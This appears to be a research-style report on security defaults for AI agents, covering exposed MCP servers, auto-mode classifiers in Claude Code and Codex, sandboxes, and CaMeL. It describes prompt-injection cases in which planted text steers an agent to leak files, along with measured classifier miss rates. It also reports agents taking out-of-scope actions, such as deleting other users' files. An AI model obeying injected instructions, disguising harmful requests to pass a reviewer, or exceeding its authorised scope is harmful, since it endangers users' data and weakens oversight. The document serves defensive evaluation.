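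OpenClaw's *Security* describes the current defaults as conservative but lists containers as a deliberate exception. A container has its own internal network, so the owner's browser could not reach a program that accepts connections only from inside the container. As with MongoDB and AWS, the default depends on how people set the product up. The security gap is smaller with OpenClaw because the owner still has to configure authentication.

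### Tool servers without a sign-in

Agents often reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, such as "search the customer database" or "run a command", and runs them on request. The standard began as a way to connect programs on one machine, where a sign-in seemed unnecessary, and its first version did not require one.

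A revision in March 2025 added rules for OAuth, which lets a user grant one program limited access to another. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that authentication was still optional, and that Bitsight had found about 1,000 servers with no access controls.

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) also looked for these servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) provide later counts. All four studies collected likely addresses from internet scans or public lists and checked which ones behaved like MCP servers.

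| Study | Servers found | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools to anyone |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, 30% used OAuth |
| Censys | 12,520 on 28 April 2026, over 21,000 by 6 May | 687 of the 12,520 offered control of the underlying system |
| Padilla | 640 in July 2026, of which 414 tested | 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth |

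Padilla's 91.8% counts servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a key, so it isn't directly comparable with the 41% that Zhou and colleagues found. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth, which is the closer comparison.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly put online without a sign-in. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Censys suspected that one of the most alarming servers it found was a decoy. Padilla found that 41.6% of servers disappeared within three days, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

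Requiring OAuth would not be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. Owners can't count on going unnoticed either. The SANS Internet Storm Center examined 14 days of logs from an ordinary small web server and found that somebody had been systematically searching it for MCP servers and AI assistants' configuration files, though it had neither.

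TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the MCP standard acknowledges the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent and tool safety, so whoever builds or runs each part has to do it. Padilla notes that popular hosting platforms give new servers a public address without requiring a sign-in. Like the hosting companies that turned on HTTPS for their customers, these platforms could require a sign-in for every new MCP server by default, with an option to turn it off for services meant for everyone, such as weather forecasts.

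### Generated apps with database rules off

AI app builders such as Lovable let someone describe an app in plain language and publish it without reading the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Suppose a hairdresser uses one to make a booking app. The page in each customer's browser sends requests directly to a database run by another company, such as Supabase. The page shows customers only their own bookings, but a stranger can send the database a different request. Only row-level security, a set of database rules for who may see which rows, can stop that request from returning everyone's bookings.

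In March 2025, Matt Palmer found that apps built with Lovable often lacked secure access rules (*Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) reports that more than 170 apps were exposed. An app's owner would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the app works equally well with the rules off. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody complains about having too much access.

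According to Supabase's documentation at the time, row-level security was on by default for tables made in its visual editor, but anyone who created a table with database commands had to turn it on. AI models generally write database commands, so their users could easily miss the safer default.

Lovable disputes the official entry for the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the app's data. This is a poor way to divide the work, even if it settles who is legally responsible. The customer chose the product to avoid dealing with code, and the people whose bookings leak never agreed to this arrangement. Lovable is also far better placed to write the access rules, since its software creates the tables.

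The company has moved some way towards this. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a security scan in Lovable that finds problems and can fix them automatically. A scan can easily detect a missing rule, but checking whether a rule is right requires information about who should see the data.

The problem extends beyond Lovable. In January 2026 a misconfigured Supabase database exposed the keys and private messages of more than 32,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed vibe-coded apps it examined, with broken access control among the main problems. The most effective remedies it tested were a security-hardened harness (the software around the model) and instructions asking for production-ready code.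 A platform could build in both, so the hairdresser would not need to know about either.

### Official guidance on agents

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. It lists privilege risks first and has separate advice on designing, developing and deploying agents. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) adds that authentication, authorisation and input checks remain necessary, and that MCP has gaps to close before it is safe for security-critical use.

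This advice suits an organisation with someone to carry it out. It is unlikely to reach a person who rents a server after watching a video about OpenClaw. OpenClaw's installer already showed a stern warning, and Cruz describes people clicking through it to get the agent running. These users depend on the default, so the advice will help them only if it leads makers and hosting companies to change that default.

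### The makers' case for open defaults

Makers have a reason to ship products open, since a developer may try three databases in an afternoon and keep the first one that works. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, a post on MongoDB's own blog, Ottenheimer writes that users appreciated how easily they could install the database, and that this led to its wide adoption. A test database usually holds nothing worth stealing, and its owner can tighten the settings before adding real data.

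But a trial can turn into a working system without anyone reviewing its settings. An open default also helps less than it seems to, because someone trying a database on a laptop is already on the same machine, where a local-only default doesn't get in the way. OpenClaw had a local-only default on ordinary computers and still earned more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of programmers' interest, within about two months. It might have grown faster with an open default.

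The difficulty comes later, when someone first needs to connect from another machine. Makers should focus on making that step safe and easy, since people who get stuck there will look for a workaround. An automatically generated token takes the owner little time, while setting up a private network may take an evening.

An open default is easier to justify for what an agent may do than for who may connect to it. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation stated that the agent could run commands without approval prompts by default, and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The default assumes one trusted user, and judging by Windows Vista's prompts, that user would probably soon approve most requests without reading them. But the agent also reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and a prompt injection in one of them could make it run a harmful command even if no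 outsider can connect to it. Coding agents also run commands on their users' machines, so their makers face the same choice about approval prompts.

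## Coding agents: from approval prompts to automated review

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before it edited a file or ran most commands. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and many found ways to stop them from appearing. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individuals and teams, so that a second AI model now checks the agent's riskier actions and the user sees far fewer prompts.

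### What users did with the prompts

Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to fix the booking page on her website. The agent edits three files, runs the tests, installs a missing package and runs the tests again. Under the original default, Ana could see six permission prompts for one small repair, all for steps she would expect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. Its figures on how people avoided the prompts point the same way:

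- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules, such as one allowing any Python program, were nearly as broad.
- 62% had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

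The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option starts a coding agent without checks. In React, a name like that helps reviewers find exceptions later, but coding agents often have no reviewer. The warning in the name also did not deter many people.

OpenAI saw the same workarounds in Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switched to full access or allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

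Some of these shortcuts led to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to decide. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

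People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before editing anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the rejections were probably requests for small changes, since users can say what to change when they decline a plan. But it is hard to ask for a change without reading the plan. Plans may also get more attention because they come once per task and describe the work in ordinary language.

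### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the replacement auto mode. It was optional from March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the version that extended it to every plan had been released by 28 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions that still start in manual mode, such as scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present.

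An action passes through up to four steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Reading files, searching and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of a project's files, so they can undo a bad edit. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command, still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything.
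2. **Fast filter.** Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked and sometimes gets it wrong. It gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. **Second look.** If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and may clear it.
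4. **Block.** If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and either tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running an unknown program, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or changing a live service. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can add limits in conversation. If Ana writes "don't push" to stop the agent from uploading her code, the classifier should block uploads until she lifts the restriction. To approve a blocked action, she has to name it specifically, and her approval normally covers it once. Such an approval is much narrower than a standing rule that allows any Python program.

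The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification for a harmful action might influence the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may carry prompt injections. A separate filter scans that material and adds a warning if it finds anything suspicious.

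Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier got worse at catching overreach when it was also given the explanations and the file contents. When it was given neither of these nor the user's messages, it caught the most overreach but blocked actions that people had plainly asked for.

The chosen design has a drawback. If Ana writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4127 on a shared computer, the classifier doesn't receive the list showing whose job that is.

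Automated review also uses computing power, which costs money. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier, which removed a reason to turn it off.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases where the agent overreached. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. With the second look, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones.

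The 17% is only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified something the user said as consent.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions for a user, ten of them dangerous, and the March error rates apply to that user's work. The figure of ten is invented.

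| | 9,990 ordinary actions | 10 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the fast filter | 849 | 9.3 |
| Still blocked after the second look | 40 | 8.3 |
| Allowed in the end | 9,950 | 1.7 |

The checks block about 48 actions, only about one in six of them dangerous. If every block interrupted the user, people might soon learn to dismiss the interruptions, as they did browser warnings. Auto mode reduces that risk by sending most blocks back to the agent, so a false alarm usually means the agent has to try again. About two of the ten dangerous actions still get through, compared with all ten if the checks are off.

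Even if errors are rare per action, they can add up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business-software company, included a block, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, about 10% of sessions with around 26 actions would include a block from false alarms alone. We therefore can't tell from the 10% figure whether the blocks prevented any harm.

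### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

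| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. For reviewers like these, keeping the prompts as a second check would add almost nothing.

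Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop supports the prediction, based on browser warnings, that people stop reading prompts they see often. But fatigue can't explain why five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. They may not have understood the command, or may never have thought they needed to read the prompts.

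They also had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment where a deleted file would not have affected them. People might be more careful with their own code, although there is little sign of this in a survey of working developers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

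Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly better, at 61%. For most types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm gave approval without close review more often than other developers. The sample was not representative, and developers reported their own habits. But few people exaggerate their carelessness, so the true figures may well be higher.

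A more serious limitation is that each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. If that careful minority exists, the new default could make them less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in its March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

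The experiment also doesn't show how well auto mode works overall. Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode got its score this way, though that rate comes from an earlier version. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also be easier to catch than actions that are harmful only because the user did not want them.

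Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged, because flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage even if just as many such actions occurred.

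### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, using 72 attacks tried ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against recent Claude models even with the checks off. This left the classifier almost nothing to catch, so the test is much better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

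In the same test, 19% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer appears to have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may be out of date.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the Claude Code classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, while Apollo held back others for a second test. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

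Zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a successful attack. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher, Rehberger, later in August succeeded in most of a small number of attempts against auto mode.

### Automatic review in Codex

Codex reached a similar arrangement from a different starting point. It runs the agent in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and programs the agent can reach, and asks for approval only when the agent needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that can answer these requests instead of the user, while the sandbox stays the same.

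Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Reading all 720 requests at ten seconds each would take a person two hours. With automatic review, the user answers three. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by the most serious kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. It never checks actions inside the sandbox, and an AI model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

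OpenAI has not made this reviewer the default. Its May 2026 documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. In October, Sina Finance (2026) reported that automatic review had become free for everyone signed in with a ChatGPT account, but that users still had to turn it on in the settings. The head of Codex said the existing default led to decision fatigue. Judging by two-step sign-in and other optional protections, most users will probably leave automatic review off, even though it is free and would save them time.

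### When the request is vague

The independent tests give much worse results, mainly because their tasks are harder to judge. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. An early version of auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Of those that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70%. Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

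In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files with certain ticket numbers. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

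The researchers recorded each agent's actions and later submitted them to its checker twice more, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating the limits.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions | Approved during the task | Approved on a second check | Approved once the limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

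The Claude Code percentages are based on only 24 actions, and the checker sometimes gave different answers about the same action. The rows also aren't a fair ranking of the checkers, because each one judged its own agent's actions. The agents' behaviour is easier to compare. Of the 128 tasks, 13 ended with an out-of-scope change in Claude Code, 24 in Qwen Code and 54 in Codex.

Stating the limits also reduced false alarms. On the second check, the three products had blocked between 10% and 42% of the permitted actions. With the extra sentence, they blocked 2 or 3%.

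Stronger models did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave each checker a stronger model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more harmless actions.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the missing rule was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so neither a checker nor a careful outsider could have identified it. But Ana knows whose files she wants to delete, so it would be worth asking her.

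Asking users to state the limits at the start of a task would probably work better than prompting them before each deletion. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks in each product with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. This result is a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. Real users would have to think of them and might leave some out.

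Auto mode may make such questions less common. According to its documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. Asking about limits once per task would add little friction, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people would think about their answers.

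### A safer default or a more convenient one

Anthropic presents auto mode as a safety improvement, and for many users it probably is one. People who used to start sessions with the checks off get a classifier that catches most dangerous commands if they switch to auto mode. But the new default does not stop them from skipping every check, and those who had chosen that as their own default may keep it. Before the change, 25% of sessions started without checks. Comparing that with the current share would show how many people the new default has protected.

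Auto mode also lets agents do more on their own, and Anthropic promotes it partly for that convenience. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished sets of code changes in the morning. An agent that runs all night has more chances to do damage than one that waits for approval.

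The tester experiment gives a rough idea of how much extra activity would cancel the benefit. Testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through as under manual approval. If the classifier misses 17%, as it did in March, the agent would have to attempt about five times as many. Anthropic says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, a much smaller increase, though some of the extra activity may never result in a finished change.

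This calculation applies only to people who approve prompts as readily as the testers did. A careful reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions lets through fewer than the classifier does, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The calculation also does not apply to vague requests, where the classifier does much worse and nobody has measured how often users would catch the mistake.

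Some of Anthropic's showcase customers follow that advice. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at the health company Garner configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are experienced users who know which tasks are risky. A default mainly affects people who have not thought about it, and they are less likely to switch modes at the right moment.

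The approval rate also doesn't show that users wanted to hand over the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Such prompts might have improved the old default, but the tester experiment did not include them; it compared auto mode only with Claude Code's existing prompts.

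The evidence still favours automated review over asking the user to approve every command. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts this in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but notes that the classifier allowed 11% of dangerous commands. He also wants more outside confirmation of the prompt-injection results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agents.

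## Sandboxes and agent designs that limit harm by construction

A sandbox fixes an agent's limits in advance, so a command that would exceed them fails even if nobody has recognised it as harmful. An automatic reviewer, by contrast, has to assess each action and sometimes gets it wrong. Sandboxes are the closest AI counterpart to the safe types that keep certain bugs out of web code.

### What a sandbox enforces

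Suppose Ana's coding agent repairs her booking page again, this time in a sandbox. The operating system lets the agent's commands, and every program they start, change files only in the project folder, so a mistaken command can't delete her photos. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards it only to approved addresses. If the agent needs to download a missing package, Ana can approve the download site.

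Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), which announced a sandbox for Claude Code, explains why an agent needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's private keys to an attacker. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A sandbox also reduces interruptions, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

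Products differ in which settings they turn on by default. The settings below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's documentation and, for OpenClaw, the security company Sophos. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Product | On by default | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access | Network access, and a list of permitted addresses |
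| Claude Code, on the user's computer | No sandbox | A sandbox for shell commands, or a container or virtual machine for the whole program |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Code runs in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects | Connections to other services |
| OpenClaw | No sandbox | A separate container for each session |

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it should stop instead, but it does so only if users choose that setting.

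Codex also has a weak point. Once a user turns on network access, commands can connect to any public address unless the user also turns on a second feature that restricts connections. A user who wants to allow one download site may therefore allow nearly all public sites.

### Fixed limits or a classifier

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections against prompt injection are non-deterministic, so they may not give the same answer every time. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

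An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. In the tests Anthropic cites, prompt injections succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Willison also noted that auto mode's rules let the agent install any package the project already listed. If an attacker had taken over one of those packages, the classifier would probably let it in. A sandbox would let it in too, but would limit what it could reach.

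The case for fixed limits is strongest when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted an action has little basis for blocking such a request, whereas file and network limits apply no matter who gave the instruction.

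Anthropic argues the opposite in its article on auto mode, though not as a direct reply to Willison. It says sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. If Ana's tests use a database on another machine, she has to permit that address, and her next project may need a different one. Cowork's virtual machine caused other problems. When it failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only its code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

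OpenAI's experience suggests that this upkeep is manageable for a company. Most of the Codex actions in its internal snapshot stayed inside the sandbox, but only after staff had configured it. OpenAI adds its engineers' usual folders, permits expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Ana has no security team to do this, but the maker could do some of it, for example by permitting the main package sites from the start. Claude Code's cloud sessions already come with a default list of permitted addresses.

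The two sides disagree more about what should be on by default than about security. Anthropic's documentation says that the classifier is not an isolation boundary, and that a boundary adds protection when an agent runs unattended. An agent inside a sandbox can still ruin the project folder or send private data to a permitted address, and a classifier can help prevent this. The better default is probably a sandbox with a classifier reviewing requests to leave it. Codex users get this if they turn on automatic review.

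### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

File and network limits are too coarse for some tasks. An email agent must be able to send email, so a sandbox that lets it send a document to Bob also lets it send the document to a stranger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in research towards fixed policies that a program outside the model enforces on each action. One influential example is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

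CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like this one: "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. The details are in my notes." If Ana makes that request, CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. **Plan.** A planning model receives Ana's request and a description of the available tools, but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
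2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. Nothing in the notes can add a step to it.
3. **Read.** A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. **Label.** The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the notes carries their label too.
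5. **Check.** Before each tool runs, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. Ana's policy might allow email only to people she trusts. If Bob's address is on her list, the email goes out, and otherwise the interpreter asks her.

Suppose someone plants a sentence in the notes telling the agent to email Ana's payroll file to a stranger. The sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that fetches the payroll file. The sentence might still make the model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had this flaw. In CaMeL, the policy check catches the changed address because the stranger is not on Ana's list.

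Google's database functions similarly keep users' text separate from commands. Both protections have limits. With CaMeL, the planted sentence could name a different document that Bob is allowed to read, and CaMeL would send him the wrong file, because the labels record who may receive a document but not which one Ana meant.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, along with planted attacks. *Kairos* (2026) compares several defences on it, including a new one of its own and Progent, which also enforces fixed policies from outside the model:

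| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 28.3% |
| Progent | 82.1% | 5.4% |
| Kairos | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| CaMeL | 40.4% | 0.4% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 tasks and let through none of 629 attacks. Both papers propose competing systems, so their authors had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

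By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to an undefended agent's. The policy checks may explain much of the disagreement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. But without the checks, nothing in CaMeL would stop the switched address in Ana's example, so the lower figures are the fairer guide to how CaMeL performs with full protection.

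Some of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know in advance what form each tool's output will take. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If Ana asks her agent to do whatever Bob's latest email requests, the steps are in the untrusted text, and the planner can't work them out from her request.

The drop in task completion under CaMeL may shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Its completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents, but the gap was 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

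Stronger models also resist more attacks on their own. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, none of the attacks succeeded against undefended agents running GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than the model's resistance, since adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model in a large test. CaMeL's fixed plan therefore still has value, but an assistant that fails half its tasks is a poor default because people would soon switch the protection off.

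### Extensions in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee is weaker when agents work in teams. Agents often instruct each other in plain language, and if those instructions include text from an untrusted source, the receiving agent treats that text as part of its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that protecting each agent separately can't rule this out. They solve this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels.

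Planning is harder still for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planner can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice. The resulting programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading web page can't add a step to such a plan, but it can steer the agent into the wrong branch. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because a click may close a notice or delete an account depending on what is under the pointer.

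*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Khodayari et al., 2026) presents a design that hides the whole screen from the planner by default and uses fixed rules to reveal only trusted parts. Anything the rules overlook stays hidden, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Other work makes the guarantee more reliable. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels and built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts.

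Someone still has to write the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain them, and that frequent questions about unfamiliar recipients could tire people. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

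- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads all of Ana's mail and replies freely has all three properties, so a planted message could make it forward her inbox to a stranger. Under Meta's rule, the assistant could read mail only from senders she trusts. Or it could read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after she has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

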